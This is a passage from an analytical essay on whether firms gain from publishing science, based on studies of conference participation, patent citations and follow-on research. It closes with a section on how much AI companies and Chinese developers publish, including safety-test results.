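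First, the new estimate applies only to researchers whose choice of conference depends on the flight. They may travel less and be harder to meet elsewhere, so a conference makes more difference. Second, firms and scientists may choose conferences where they can meet people they have little contact with. A firm would be less likely to cite such people anyway, so the simple comparison would understate the effect of meeting them. Third, the data treat a paper the same way whether one of its authors attends or five do. If a direct flight brings more of them, the firm has more chances to talk to them, and the new estimate includes that benefit.

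The first explanation fits poorly with their other results. Direct flights mattered less to teams with highly productive authors, but sharing a conference had a larger effect for these teams. Firms therefore seemed to learn more from the researchers who were less responsive to flights.

The gap may also be due to chance. The margin of error around the estimate of 30 runs from about 7 to 54, which includes the first estimate of 12. When Baruffaldi and Poege allowed for possible links between results for the same firm, the effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level. There is good evidence that sharing a conference matters, but not that the true figure is closer to 30 than to 12.

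### Presenting one paper was not enough

The benefit depended heavily on how a firm took part in a conference. The table shows direct-flight estimates of how many more papers out of every 10,000 a firm cited because it had been at the same conference as their authors.

| How the firm took part | All firms | The 50 firms with the most scientists | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, no sponsorship | 1 | 14 | No |
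| Sponsorship, no papers | 36 | 92 | No |
| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | 87 | 122 | Yes |
| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | 197 | 242 | Yes |
| At least one paper and sponsorship | 298 | 323 | Yes |

At a conference with 100 papers, a firm that both presented and sponsored would later cite about three more of them, while a firm that presented one paper would cite almost no more. The estimate for a single paper is fairly precise, since even the top of its margin of error is only about 22 per 10,000. The estimate for sponsorship alone is much less precise, so sponsors without papers may have learned something. It is also unclear whether sponsorship adds to the benefit of presenting many papers, because the margins of error in the last two rows overlap.

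Baruffaldi and Poege think reputation explains why each extra paper a firm presented added more than the one before. A firm with several good papers shows that it has something to offer, so other scientists have more reason to talk to its staff. This fits Hicks's account of how researchers barter knowledge. If the firm only had to be in the same building as other scientists, one presenter should have been enough, and each extra paper should have added less.

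However, the firms chose how many papers to present, and the flights did not affect that choice. Suppose a company has 50 researchers working on databases and two on graphics. It will present more papers at a database conference, and its staff will also understand more of what they hear there. So the number of papers may simply reflect how much the company knows about the subject.

The pattern among the 50 largest research firms rules out one version of this objection, that small firms presented little and learned little because they lacked scientists. Baruffaldi and Poege also controlled for each firm's overall strength each year, so the differences came mainly from the same firm taking part more heavily in some conferences than others. But they acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in what a firm knows about each conference's subject.

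Either explanation supports Rosenberg, but only the reputation explanation gives firms a reason to publish. To separate the two, an economist would need an event that changed how many papers a firm presented but not how much research it did, such as an unexpected legal ban on disclosing certain results.

Firms also learned more from papers similar to their own research, and the effect was stronger for firms with more scientists. It was weaker for papers with a larger share of female authors, which Baruffaldi and Poege link to earlier findings that informal socialising at conferences favours men. Conferences therefore seem to help well-placed firms learn more about what they already study, and to do less for firms trying to enter a new field.

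### Firms that only listen

The access view would be much weaker if firms could learn as much by attending conferences without presenting. But the proceedings don't list people who only attended, so they don't distinguish a firm whose staff came to listen from one that sent nobody.

Baruffaldi and Poege looked for indirect evidence by studying firms near the venue that neither presented nor sponsored, since these could easily send people to listen. Presenting a paper at the conference raised by 0.6 percentage points the chance that at least one of these local firms cited it, compared with 2.1 points for the firms that took part. They interpreted the smaller effect as a sign that listening has less effect than taking part.

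This is weaker evidence against listening than it seems. The increase of 0.6 points for local firms was larger than their average chance of citing a given paper, which was 0.4 per cent, while the increase of 2.1 points for participating firms was slightly smaller than their average of 2.5 per cent. Local firms also showed a larger increase in patents citing the authors' earlier work. These estimates cover whole groups of firms, and nobody knows how many local firms sent anyone to the conferences, so they can't show how much one listener learns. But a firm may still be able to learn a good deal without presenting.

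A firm's presenters can also pass on what they hear to their colleagues. Baruffaldi and Poege interviewed more than 50 people at conferences in 2018 and 2019, and found that company scientists often had to write reports or give talks for colleagues who had not attended. In the data, company scientists who had probably attended a conference were more likely to cite its papers in their later work. Their colleagues who had probably not attended were also more likely to cite them, but the increase was less than half as large. The presenters seem to have acted as gatekeepers of the kind Cohen and Levinthal described.

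### Collaboration and hiring

Over the next five years, sharing a conference also raised the chance that a firm wrote a paper with at least one of the authors by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.7 per cent. The increase was largest for firms that both presented papers and sponsored the conference. This supports the idea that publishing helps firms form relationships with outside scientists, and suggests that some of the joint papers Cockburn and Henderson counted may result from a firm's participation in science rather than just from the firm's quality.

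By contrast, attending the same conference as a rival company's scientists seemed to make a firm less likely to collaborate with them later, although the flight instrument was too weak here to give much confidence in this result.

The chance that the firm hired one of the authors rose by about 0.2 percentage points, from an average of 0.6 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant across all firms. The effect was larger for firms that both presented and sponsored. Recruiters said they had struggled to engage researchers when they went to conferences without scientists. Papers may therefore help a firm recruit, even if the people it hires don't insist on the right to publish, by giving its scientists something to discuss with candidates.

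Firms also became more likely to cite the authors' earlier work. The chance of a patent citing it rose by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 per cent. These papers had come out before the conference, so firms could already have read them. Meeting the authors apparently drew firms' attention to work they had overlooked or helped them see how to use it.

Baruffaldi and Poege recorded whether a firm cited a paper within five years, which makes it harder to say whether conferences speed up learning. Under this measure, a firm that cited a paper after four years counts as having gained whether, without the conference, it would have cited the paper after seven years or never. The results show that firms make more use of a paper within a fixed period, which may or may not mean that they use it sooner.

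### What patent citations miss

When Baruffaldi and Poege left out the citations that patent examiners had added, sharing a conference still raised the chance of a citation by 24 per 10,000. The firm's lawyers could have added the remaining citations, but they have little reason to favour papers from a conference the firm's scientists attended. Baruffaldi and Poege also cite a 2013 study by Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen, which found that patent citations to papers corresponded well with managers' reports of using public research.

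A more serious possibility is that conferences change which papers inventors remember. An engineer who needs to cite something on image compression may choose a paper she heard presented in Vancouver over an equally good one from Kyoto, even if neither influenced her invention. To check this, Baruffaldi and Poege compared the text of firms' later papers with that of the papers the firms had encountered at conferences. The firms' research became more similar to those papers, so conferences seem to have affected what their scientists worked on. But the firms may have used these ideas in place of others, without using more outside science overall.

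The study covers conferences only through 2010, and much has changed since. The average conference had about 82 papers. At NeurIPS in 2017, Google alone had 75, and 84 sponsors paid a total of $1.76 million. Baruffaldi and Poege estimate that Google spent about $260,000 to take part, not counting the cost of the research it presented. A company with three papers might attract attention at a small conference but go unnoticed at one this large. Many AI researchers also now post their papers online before presenting them, so conferences may matter less for finding new results and more for meeting the researchers.

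Patent citations are an especially poor measure of what AI companies learn, because much of it may never appear in a patent. Several company scientists told Baruffaldi and Poege that research close to product development was normally a trade secret and that people working on it would not discuss it at conferences. Citations in a firm's own papers, which also rose after shared conferences, capture some of the learning that patents miss, but only while the firm keeps publishing.

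## Does a firm gain or lose when others build on its papers?

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, researchers at IBM's Zurich laboratory, reported signs of superconductivity, the ability to carry electricity without resistance, at a higher temperature than anyone had seen. Scientists around the world quickly reproduced and improved on the result. Economists have since used this case to make opposite points about whether firms profit from publishing.

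Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, treat IBM's discovery of high-temperature superconductors as a warning. They quote Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher, who compared it with Xerox's work on photocopying. Xerox had years to patent related techniques because hardly anyone else was interested, whereas groups at Houston, Alabama and Bell Labs made important further discoveries within weeks of IBM's announcement. If the new superconductors had become a big business, IBM would have had to share the profits with whoever held the patents on those later discoveries.

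*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) presents the same case as a gain. IBM cited the original paper in 16 of its patents, worth an estimated $146 million. Scientists outside IBM cited it in 6,166 papers. About 64,000 papers cited those papers, and another 381,000 cited the 64,000. Another 563 IBM patents, worth an estimated $1.9 billion, cited this later work.

IBM did not earn $1.9 billion by publishing one paper. A patent that cites one of 450,000 later papers may owe little to Bednorz and Müller, and IBM might have made many of the inventions anyway. But the case shows that the same paper can both help competitors and lead outsiders to do work that IBM later uses.

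### What firms lose when rivals use their science

Arora and Belenzon had already studied why large companies were publishing less. They and Sheer then examined one possible reason, that competitors were making more use of the companies' published research. Their full manuscript, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), covers 3,807 listed American manufacturing firms from 1980 to 2015, with about 800,000 papers and 1.3 million patents.

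They measured a firm's use of its own science by how often its patents cited its papers. To measure rivals' use, they counted citations from other firms' patents, giving more weight to those from firms that sold similar products. Suppose a drug company's paper receives ten citations from a close competitor, with a weight of 0.9, and ten from a chipmaker, with a weight of 0.1. The paper then has 9 + 1 = 10 rival citations. Firms received an average of 8.6 citations from other companies in years when they had at least one cited paper, but only 3.1 after this weighting. Much of the knowledge that spreads to other companies therefore goes to ones that compete with the firm only a little or not at all.

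The table shows how a firm's market value relative to its assets, and its number of papers, changed when citations rose by 10 per cent.

| Source of the extra citations | Market value, simple comparison | Market value, with instrument | Papers, simple comparison | Papers, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own patents | +0.25% | +2.3% | +0.7% | +0.9% |
| Rivals' patents | −0.4% | −4.1% | −0.8% | −1.5% |

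The simple comparison, which follows each firm over time, may understate the harm because when a subject becomes promising, the firm may publish more on it while rivals patent more. Arora and colleagues therefore used R&D tax credits as an instrumental variable. When a credit makes research cheaper for rivals, they patent more and so cite more of the firm's papers, even if the science is no more promising than before.

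But a rival with a tax credit may also develop better products and take the firm's customers without using any of its papers. The tax credit can therefore lower the firm's market value in a second way, so the 4.1 per cent probably includes some effect of ordinary competition. In the simple comparison, the loss of market value shrank by more than a quarter when the economists accounted for R&D by rivals and by firms working on similar technology. They do not claim that any of these estimates are causal.

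By their estimates, half to two-thirds of a citation from a firm's own patents offsets one from the patents of another company of average closeness. A firm therefore doesn't need to keep all the benefits of its science to itself. But it can't easily publish only the papers that are useless to others, because papers that a firm cited in its own patents received an average of 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for the rest.

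Over the period, corporate patents became about 350 per cent more likely to cite rivals' papers and 150 per cent more likely to cite the firm's own. Arora and colleagues calculated that this change could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate publishing. That looks too high, because they multiplied an estimate for small changes by a very large change. If every 1 per cent increase in rivals' citations reduces publishing by 0.146 per cent, a 350 per cent increase reduces it by about 20 per cent, not the 50 per cent they used. Firms' greater use of their own science offsets part of this, leaving a net fall of about 13 per cent. Since papers fell by about 60 per cent relative to sales, rivals' use of science looks like a contributing cause rather than the main one.

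### How outside work finds its way back

Shvadron used the same group's database to study follow-on research, meaning outsiders' work that builds on a firm's published findings. Firms later cited only 7 per cent of the papers they had published up to 2000 directly in their own patents. For another 33 per cent, the firm's patents cited outside work that built on the paper.

He counted three generations of follow-on research. A university paper that cites IBM's paper belongs to the first generation, a paper that cites the university paper belongs to the second, and a paper that cites that one belongs to the third. On average, firms' patents cited the firms' own papers after 3.5 years and the three generations of follow-on research after 8.2, 11.2 and 13.4 years.

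The 40 per cent includes many weak links. Almost four-fifths of the indirect connections run through the second or third generation. In Shvadron's main sample, the median paper had about 2,100 follow-on papers, so a company with thousands of patents might cite one of them by chance. To interpret the 40 per cent, we would need to know how often a firm's patents lead back in the same way to a random paper from the same journal. Shvadron made this comparison for direct citations and found that firms' patents cited 5.6 per cent of the firms' own papers and 0.4 per cent of the random ones.

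He also looked for signs that company papers change what outsiders study. Papers that cited a company's work resembled it more closely than their authors' previous papers did. The company may have drawn these researchers towards its subject, or they may already have been moving that way and cited its paper because it had become relevant.

### Famous neighbours in a journal

Good papers attract more follow-on research and more investment from the firm that published them, so Shvadron needed something that brought a paper more attention without making it better.

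He used the other papers in the same journal issue. Journals usually fill an issue with papers in roughly the order they accept them. Before researchers read journals online, they browsed printed issues in libraries and were more likely to pick up one with a famous author. They might then notice the company's paper too.

Shvadron measured fame by the H-index. A scientist has an H-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. For each company paper, he added the two highest H-indexes among the scientists who wrote the other papers in the issue, and compared papers from the same journal and year. The main sample had 156,486 papers from 1,522 listed American firms, published between 1990 and 2012. He left out special issues and conference papers because editors don't group those by order of acceptance.

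If the neighbours' combined H-index doubled, a company paper received about 7 per cent more follow-on research. The table shows the estimated effect of doubling the follow-on research itself.

| Later outcome at the firm | Average chance | Chance after doubling | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's authors publish again | 51% | 59% | Yes |
| They file a patent at least three years later | 40% | 44% | No |
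| They file a patent at least five years later | 30% | 37% | Yes |
| At least one still publishes there ten years later | 25% | 33% | Yes |
| They write a paper with academics | 44% | 53% | Yes |
| The firm hires a prominent scientist in a related area | 8% | 12% | Yes |

The last row covers only scientists listed in a directory of prominent North American researchers, so it misses most hiring. The effect on patents is clear only after five years, which makes sense if outsiders must first do the follow-on research.

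Scientists whose papers attracted more follow-on research from outside the firm were more likely to be there ten years later, which eases the worry that publishing makes scientists harder to keep. However, Shvadron could track only scientists who were still publishing, so one who moved into product development at the same company would look as if she had left. The result may therefore partly mean that follow-on research keeps scientists publishing, rather than keeping them at the firm.

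### Can we trust the journal neighbours?

Several checks suggest that neighbours were close to random. Company scientists with higher H-indexes did not tend to appear in issues with more famous neighbours. When Shvadron replaced the real neighbours with famous authors from a different issue of the same journal and year, the replacements did not predict follow-on research. The real neighbours also predicted it more strongly in the 1990s than later, as expected if the effect depended on people browsing printed issues.

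It is harder to be sure that a paper's famous neighbours in a journal issue helped the firm only by leading to follow-on research. The firm's own engineers may have picked up the issue and noticed their colleague's paper, which could lead to a patent without any outside work. Conference organisers may also have noticed the paper and invited its author to speak. Attention from rival recruiters would instead hurt the firm by making the author more likely to leave.

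The size of the estimates is also a reason for caution. In the simple comparison, doubling a paper's follow-on research raised the chance that its authors published again by about 0.6 percentage points. With the instrument, the increase was 8.5 points, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 15 points. Shvadron suggests that famous neighbours attract readers from other fields, who may find unexpected uses for the work. He also thinks academics may avoid subjects that companies are actively developing, which would make the simple estimate too low. Both explanations are plausible, but neither obviously accounts for a roughly fifteenfold difference.

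Journal neighbours alone could never double a paper's follow-on research. If the neighbours' combined H-index doubled for 1,000 company papers, only about eight more of those papers would be followed by another from the same authors at the firm. The estimates in the table therefore assume that a small effect can be scaled up a long way. They are better evidence that follow-on research helps than of how much it helps.

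### Results, reassurance and recruits

Shvadron's most obvious explanation is that outsiders produce results the firm can use. Universal Display, which develops light-emitting materials for screens, published several papers between 2000 and 2002. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built on these papers and reported in 2005 that silver could replace the usual material for one of the electrodes. Two years later, a Universal Display researcher applied for a patent on using a thin layer of silver or a similar metal to improve a screen's colours.

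Shvadron counted a later patent by a paper's authors as using follow-on research if it cited any of that research. Doubling the follow-on research raised the chance of such a patent from about 4 to 8 per cent. But firms can cite outside work without building on it. In 2008, Adobe published a paper about video-editing tools that depended on separating objects from their background. Academics then developed better separation methods, and an Adobe patent filed in 2013 cited some of them, mainly to show that Adobe's new method performed better.

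Follow-on research can also reassure managers that a line of research is sound. Cockburn and Henderson argued that drug companies could use outside scientists' opinions to judge their own staff. A former employee of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, wrote in 2023 that Google for a time linked researchers' promotion to outside recognition. Shvadron found that follow-on research also led to more patents that did not cite it. Doubling the amount of follow-on research raised the chance of such a patent from 30 to 36 per cent, and the effect was slightly larger for less prominent authors, whose work managers would find harder to judge. This fits the idea that follow-on research reassures managers, though inventors may also use outside ideas without citing them.

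Finally, a firm can learn from follow-on research whom it might want to hire or work with. The company now called Sarepta Therapeutics developed a molecule that binds to genetic material, and its scientists published a review of the design in 1997. A group at the University of Western Australia adapted the molecule to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Sarepta licensed the group's patents in 2013, and in 2016 its drug became the first approved in the United States for the disease. Like Du Pont with Dacron, Sarepta had to pay for rights to work that grew out of its own research, but it gained a treatment it might not have found alone.

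Contact with people may matter more than the papers. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that people trained at universities increase innovation in firms, while advances in abstract knowledge alone have little or no effect. They also found that university inventions replace some that companies would have made themselves. A professor who builds on a company's paper may therefore become a valuable employee or the founder of a competing start-up. In Shvadron's data, an inventor shared a name with a cited author in only 2.65 per cent of the citations from firms' patents to follow-on research, so firms seem to use most of this work without involving its authors in the invention.

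### Which firms benefit most

Follow-on research was more likely to lead to later patents if the firm had already patented something related to the original paper. A related patent gives the firm some control over the products that outsiders' discoveries make possible. The benefit was also larger when the firm had written the paper without university co-authors. Shvadron suggests that a firm that relies on academics may lack the ability to use the follow-on research. This complicates the finding that drug companies with more joint papers were more productive, although a firm can benefit from a collaboration and still be poorly placed to continue the work after it ends.

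Firms gained more from others building on their papers in young fields than in crowded ones, where plenty of outsiders would have worked on the subject anyway. The benefit also seemed larger in fields with more public funding, perhaps because publicly funded results are easier for a company to use, but this difference was not quite statistically significant in the instrumental-variable estimate. Shvadron warns against reading any of these differences as causal, since firms chose what to patent, whom to work with and which fields to enter.

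A firm also needs a use for what outsiders discover. In 2004 researchers at Bell Laboratories, by then part of Lucent, found a way to use electricity to control liquids on very finely textured surfaces. Lucent hoped to use it in batteries, while many outsiders applied it to miniature devices for chemical and medical tests. More than 2,400 patents cited the follow-on research, but none belonged to Bell Laboratories or Lucent. Nelson argued that broad firms can use more of their own discoveries, and the same seems true of other people's extensions of those discoveries.

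Some papers attract little follow-on research. Lockheed Martin, which makes aircraft and weapons, published a paper on a specialised antenna in 2005 that outsiders cited only 16 times, probably because few academics worked on the subject. At Lockheed, 15 per cent of papers led to outside work that the company's patents later cited, compared with 41 per cent at the biotechnology company Amgen.

### When the gain exceeds the loss

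The two main studies are compatible because Arora, Belenzon and Sheer counted rivals' patents, which often protect competing products, while Shvadron counted outsiders' papers, which mostly came from universities and other public institutions. Belenzon (2006), in *Knowledge Flow and Sequential Innovation*, had already shown that a spillover can raise the original inventor's returns if later advances feed back into the inventor's own research, and reduces them if they don't.

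Shvadron's comparison of whole firms shows a similar pattern. Firms published more papers when they had used more follow-on research in their own patents, and fewer when other firms had used more of it in theirs. He could not use the journal instrument here, so these are only correlations. He also tried to separate follow-on papers by companies from those by universities and found similar effects, but famous neighbours increased both kinds at once, so he could not tell which kind had helped.

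For a single project, publishing pays if:

k·F / (1 + r)^t > L

- F is what the follow-on research would be worth to the firm if it could use all of it.
- k is the share of that value the firm can capture.
- t is how many years the firm has to wait for it.
- r is the yearly return the firm could earn on its money elsewhere.
- L is what the firm loses by publishing.

In the example of the $10 million basic research project, publishing cost the firm $4 million compared with secrecy. Suppose the follow-on research would be worth $20 million to a firm that could use all of it, and the firm could earn 8 per cent a year on other investments. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

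| Situation | Share captured | Wait | Gain in today's money | Loss from publishing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with many product lines | 50% | 8 years | 5.4 | 4 | +1.4 |
| Firm with few product lines | 30% | 8 years | 3.2 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Many product lines, slower follow-on research | 50% | 13 years | 3.7 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Few product lines, but a patent filed first | 30% | 8 years | 3.2 | 2 | +1.2 |

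With an eight-year wait, the firm has to capture at least 37 per cent of the value to justify publishing. A patent lowers that threshold by reducing the loss to rivals. The threshold is also lower when a finding does little for rivals' products, which may be true of some research on AI safety. Selective revealing follows the same logic: the firm publishes the part that outsiders are likely to improve and keeps secret the part that rivals would copy.

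Nobody has measured all the terms of this formula for real papers. Every paper in Shvadron's sample had been published, so he compared papers that attracted more follow-on research with papers that attracted less, and could not observe what would have happened if the firm had kept the findings secret. He also measured papers, patents and staff rather than profits.

Managers may underestimate the gain because it arrives late. Arora and colleagues found that firms published more when their patents cited their own recent papers, no more than about five years old, but not when their patents cited older ones. If managers judge a laboratory by what the company has used in the past five years, they will count most of the direct benefits of its papers but miss nearly all the benefits that come back through outsiders' work. A manager with a short horizon will also see the losses first, because rivals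 can start using a paper within weeks, as they did with IBM's superconductor.

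## What AI companies publish and what they keep back

Large American companies were already publishing less science by the 2000s, but they published more in AI. Until the 2000s, universities and companies had split AI research fairly evenly, according to Eastwood in an article for MIT's business school. Companies later took the lead because they had more computing power and data and could hire talented people more easily. In the 2010s, Google, Facebook and Microsoft sent papers to the same conferences as university groups, and those groups built on the results. Albergotti's article in Semafor describes this as a virtuous cycle.

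In 2017 a team at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Anyone could use the design, and in 2018 OpenAI released GPT-1, a language model built on it. OpenAI also released the model's code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI and much of the industry began keeping their models' weights and training procedures secret with GPT-3, which appeared in 2020.

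OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and design. The company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores and discussed risks, but left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, since both are reasons to withhold the same details.

Google DeepMind kept publishing openly for longer. Then in 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. One of its researchers told the newspaper he or she could hardly imagine the lab releasing the transformer paper now. A delay lets a company keep a head start and still publish, but it can hurt the researchers. If a university group publishes the same discovery during those six months, that group gets the credit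 for being first, which Dasgupta and David regard as the main reward in open science.

### How much AI start-ups publish

In 2015, John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies how scientists do research, was the first to point out publicly that the blood-testing company Theranos had published no peer-reviewed evidence for its technology. Theranos later turned out to have committed fraud. In July 2026 his group posted *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a study of AI unicorns (private companies worth more than $1 billion). Xu (2026) describes the findings in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article in China Science Daily.

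The group searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from all 317 AI unicorns that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. It counted a paper only if a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, which usually means she did much of the work or led it. The search found 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed. More than half of the companies had none. Together, the unicorns produced about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025.

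The top 5 per cent of companies, about 16 in all, received more than 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI received nearly 40 per cent. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. Ioannidis finds it contradictory that an industry said to be reshaping science has published so little research, and asks how anyone could judge whether its claims are true without it.

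These numbers make the AI industry look more secretive than it is. Google, Meta and Microsoft publish heavily but are publicly traded, so they don't count as unicorns. Many unicorns sell software built on other companies' models and may have no basic research to publish. The figure of eight people at OpenAI also depends on the five-paper threshold. If 100 researchers at a lab had each led four papers, none of them would be counted. The study leaves out papers that a university student led with a company's help, which Cockburn and Henderson would have counted as a sign of connectedness.

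Ioannidis had earlier found that 18 health unicorns, in fields such as digital health and genomics, had published 425 papers, according to MedCity News. That is about 24 each, compared with between six and seven for the AI unicorns. The two studies searched in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that secrecy is more common in AI. Few of the health papers were highly cited either (34 of the 425). Ioannidis accepted that companies sometimes had good reasons for publishing little.

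The AI study did not track blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, points out that peer review can take months or years, which is too slow for a start-up. Many companies therefore announce a model in a blog post or report and release code or data with it. The omission matters most for the frontier labs, because a lab could post detailed findings every week and still have a count of zero in the study. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of its models on its own website.

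However, a company may get less back from a blog post than from a paper, even though the post can give outsiders just as much information. Baruffaldi and Poege found that firms learned the most from other people's work at conferences where they presented several papers themselves, and publishing a blog post doesn't involve going to a conference.

### A shrinking share of a growing field

At five leading AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI model to read 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024. They checked 160 by hand and found that the model had identified company authors correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

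A falling share of papers is not enough to show, as Coakley and colleagues infer, that companies now publish fewer papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of company papers would have fallen only if the companies' share had dropped by more than about 45 per cent from its 2021 level. If the share dropped by less, companies published more papers than before, but their output grew more slowly than the field.

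Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar peak when they searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences for company funding. The share that acknowledged such funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures probably miss a good deal of research done inside companies, since employees have little reason to acknowledge their salaries as funding.

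Both declines seem to have begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed cannot have started them. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were saving money and had found quicker ways to publish. Meta and OpenAI, for instance, released their reports on the LLaMA and GPT-4 models without going through a conference.

They also found that company-funded papers were more influential, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. Their best-known figures are that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 and 2 per cent of the other two groups. These are harder to interpret because they come from a version of the H-index, which sets a different citation threshold for each group. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count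 as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, funding accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how often papers are cited. They give the figure as 13.3 per cent because they didn't square the correlation, which was 0.133. Their data also can't support their suggestion that companies no longer need leading conferences to attract attention, because all the company papers they compared had appeared at those conferences.

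Collaboration with universities has held up better. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that joint papers at leading conferences have grown in number and share since 2017 and 2018. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also finds a rising share in most of the five subfields it covers. The first study's list of the ten most active companies includes Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Labs that specialise in frontier models may be writing far fewer papers with academics than companies that sell many other products.

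Collaboration between company researchers and others also remains low. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied AI preprints, which rose from about 1,000 a month in 2021 to more than 4,000 by mid-2025. They found far fewer joint papers than there would be if researchers chose their co-authors at random. For example, if a fifth of researchers worked for companies and every paper had two authors, random pairing would make 32 per cent of papers joint. Some shortfall from the random level is expected, because researchers mostly work with colleagues nearby.

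### Safety results from Chinese developers

Safety research is a small part of AI research, so trends in AI papers as a whole may not reflect it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. A company can also publish general safety research without disclosing how its own models did in safety tests.

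The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a safety result published by the developer to 31 of the models, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of those had a published result by the day of their release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

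The companies may have tested many of these models privately. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, also runs its own tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 round in which the institute assessed 15 models from three companies and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. But CAICT leaves the names out of most of the results it reports, so customers can learn little from them about a particular model. The figure of 3.6 per cent also depends on what counts as a model. A developer that tests one model and then releases ten small variations of it could have a result for only one release in eleven.

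Most Chinese labs do publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. By early 2024 Anthropic was doing almost the reverse, publishing safety research while withholding findings about capabilities. On the rivalry view, one explanation for the Chinese pattern is that free weights attract developers to a company's models, while a poor safety score might drive them away.

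### Why secrecy pays more in AI than in drugs

A drug company can publish a discovery and still own it, because its patent covers a particular molecule and the company can easily tell when a rival is selling the same one. A method for training an AI model is harder to protect, because competitors use it inside their own data centres, where the patent owner can't see it. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, told Xu that AI companies therefore often gain little by disclosing a technical advance.

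Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, gave the transformer as the classic warning against publishing. Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google for using it. Google did gain from publishing, though, because its Gemini models also use the transformer and researchers around the world have spent years improving the design. Shvadron found this kind of follow-on research valuable, and the transformer has led to much more of it, but OpenAI could use the same improvements, which was a problem for Google.

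Rivals can also act on an AI paper much sooner than on a drug paper. An AI company can try a new training method within weeks, while a drug company that reads about a promising protein is still many years from selling a product. Suppose a method gives a lab a lead worth $10 million a month, and rivals would need 12 months to discover it themselves but only three after reading a paper. Publishing at once costs the lab nine months of its lead, or $90 million. If it waits six months, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some papers, rivals have the method after nine months and the lab loses only $30 million.

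But if rivals would have found the method in five months anyway, publishing at once costs only $20 million and publishing after six months costs nothing. Fast competitors therefore justify secrecy only when they depend on the paper. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model that anyone could download, matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. Its developer may have copied, hired well or made its own discoveries, but withholding papers did not keep it far behind.

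A rival can also learn from the model itself through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. One thought labs would hold back their largest models, partly to keep rivals from distilling them, and sell cheaper distilled versions. Twenty people are too few for a forecast, but if those who expect labs to keep these models are right, outsiders will lack access to the best models as well as to the methods behind them.

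The money at stake makes each of these problems worse. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), seven established AI companies, including Google and Meta, make up more than 35 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A better training method may also improve everything a lab sells, while a discovery about one disease usually leads to drugs for that disease. That breadth should encourage basic research, as Nelson argued, but a lab's main competitors can use the method just as widely, so the lab loses more by publishing it.

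Labs also argue that publishing could help people build dangerous models. It may, but secrecy doesn't guarantee safety either. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks published and secret research could both speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

### Can code and weights replace papers?

Ghosh thinks it matters little whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog, as long as it releases enough code, data or weights for other people to check the result and build on it. Coakley and colleagues cite a study that supports him, in which researchers tried to reproduce 22 AI papers. The researchers succeeded with six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, but with only five of the 15 that shared data alone.

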